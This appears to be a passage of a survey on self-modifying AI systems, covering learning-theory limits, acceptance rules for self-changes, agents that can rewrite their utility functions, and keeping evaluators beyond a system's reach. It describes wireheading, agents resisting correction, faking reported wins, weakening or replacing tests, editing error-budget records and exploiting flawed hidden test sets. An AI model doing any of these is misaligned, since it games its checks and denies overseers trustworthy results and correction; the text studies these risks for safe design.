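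The condition applies to all the predictors the system can reach, not to each version separately. For example, a version with a single predictor has dimension 0, but a system that can turn into any such version can reach every possible predictor.

A system that has given up too much memory can fail to learn even when the set of possible predictors has finite dimension. With *N* memory states, it can end up with at most *N* different predictors. If its task is to find a cut-off among the whole numbers, it can reach at most *N* of the infinitely many possible cut-offs, although the set of all cut-off predictors has dimension 1.

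The theorem applies classical learning theory to self-modification and requires a guarantee that holds for every possible source of examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data despite their enormous capacity. Their proof that a system will keep growing also assumes that the system's utility function rewards capacity for its own sake.

A system with unlimited capacity can still test a finished predictor on fresh examples, and the test is valid whatever set the predictor came from. The test would reject the degree-19 polynomial. But the system loses the assurance that a given amount of data will be enough to find a good predictor.

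Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. The new predictors must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The error on a separate validation set must also fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a limit on the gap between validation error and true error that, with high probability, holds for the whole family at once, and τ is a chosen margin. The guarantee follows in three steps:

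1. The new predictor's true error is at most its validation error plus ε.
2. By the second condition, this is at most the old predictor's validation error minus ε and τ.
3. The old validation error is at most the old true error plus ε, so the new true error is at least τ below the old one.

This holds even if the system uses the same validation set for every change. If the true error starts at 30% and no predictor in the family gets below 10%, a margin of 2 points allows at most ten changes.

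But a broad family needs a great deal of data. If the family is all programs up to 1,000 bytes long, then by a standard formula for finite families, the system would need about 1.1 million validation examples to bring ε down to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even then, a change would have to lower the validation error by at least 10 points.

### Agents that can change their goals

In all these results, the score stays the same while the system changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines agents that can also replace their utility function. At each step, such an agent acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use next.

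One example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent has 100 games left, gets 1 unit of utility per win, and expects to win 60 games. After the replacement, all moves would have the same utility, so it would play carelessly and win only 5. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future.

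| Type of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in use at that time | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that results from the change | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function and then has no reason to win. The ignorant agent gives the same value to replacing its utility function and keeping it, so it may make this or any other damaging change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its original function.

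Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy of a realistic agent acts as well as the original policy would, judged by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the original policy always makes the best choice. Switching to a policy that would choose worse after some possible observation would lower expected utility, so the original policy would not do it. The next policy therefore also makes the best choices, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

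An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

Keeping the original goal is harmful if designers specified it wrongly, because a realistic agent will resist correction. The agent may also switch off its own exploration, or a mechanism for learning what people value, if these lower expected utility as measured by its current goal.

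The theorem doesn't cover changes to an agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines four kinds of agent that can control their own inputs. This ability undermines those that seek reward, goals or accurate predictions, but not the one that seeks knowledge.

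The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that slightly worse choices can have much worse effects later. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 unit of reward per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. An initial choice within ε of the best can still lead to a loss of up to ε/γᵗ at step *t*, because the agent discounts that loss by γᵗ when it makes the choice.

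With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.27 after 100 steps and 15 after 500. After 688 steps it reaches 100, the most that the agent could still earn, so an agent that was nearly perfect by its own initial measure could earn nothing from then on.

An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs doesn't get steadily worse in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that its loss stays below a limit that doesn't grow with time. The exponential loss is a worst case, and it matters only if designers value the distant future more than the agent does. Still, no real system optimises perfectly, so designers can't rely on a system's preferences alone to protect its goals.

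### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The distinction between hedonistic and realistic agents also applies to acceptance rules. If the rule runs the tests that come with the candidate, a candidate can pass by replacing them with tests that always report success. Running the current version's tests prevents this, but a candidate that solves more tasks and also weakens the tests can still pass, and the rule will then use the weakened tests on every later candidate.

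The statistical guarantees assume that such changes cannot happen. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues do not let the system control the evaluator, access to the test data, the code of the statistical test or the record of the error budget, and the proofs depend on all four restrictions. A system that could lower the betting test's threshold from 20 to 1 could adopt every candidate before the first task. If it could edit the budget record, it could restart the numbering of attempts and use the same error budget again. If it could read the test tasks in advance, it could prepare a candidate that wins the bets without being better in general.

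The guarantee that the true score never falls also requires using the same evaluator throughout. Suppose version B beats version A by 82 to 80 under the original evaluator. B includes a new evaluator, under which version C beats B by 90 to 70. C might score only 30 under the original evaluator, so both comparisons can be correct without showing that C is better than A.

Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator or the test. What the argument has to show depends on the change:

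- For faster code that should give the same results, it has to show that the old and new code agree on every input. This is a claim about the code alone, so a formal proof may be feasible.
- For a new statistical test of the same true score, it has to show that the test keeps to its error limit for every candidate that is no better. The part of the error budget already used stays used.
- For a new score, it has to show that the new score is closer to what the designers want. Neither evaluator can establish this by itself.

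*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests testing a new evaluator by scoring the same frozen candidates with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. Suppose the two evaluators disagree about eight candidates, and the reference agrees with the new one on seven. If the two were equally likely to be right, the new one would do at least this well only 3.5% of the time. However, this evidence covers only candidates like those in the sample. Once the new evaluator is in use, the system will select candidates that score well on it, including any that exploit its errors.

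Without an outside reference, only the old evaluator can judge the new one. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) calls this the evaluative lock. The old evaluator might try to prove that every change the new one accepts will be an improvement, but Löb's theorem makes such a general claim hard to prove. A second acceptance rule could guard the first, but it would need guarding too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this regress and don't claim to have solved it.

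Designers can stop the regress by putting the evaluator where the system can't modify it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a safety rule inside rewritable code lasts only until the system rewrites it. A firm rule therefore has to be outside the program, such as in hardware or separate software. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* can rewrite their whole way of working, but only the fixed Lean checker determines which problems count as solved.

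*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with similar barriers. The system grades solutions in a separate environment, rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its core files, and holds unusually large gains for review. These barriers keep the evaluator unchanged but don't ensure that it is correct. Two of the hidden test sets had flaws that the agent could exploit for a full iteration before the repair. The agent wasn't allowed to repair the tests, so the correction had to come from outside. After such a correction, the system also has to retest any versions it adopted under the faulty tests, because their earlier results are no longer evidence of improvement.
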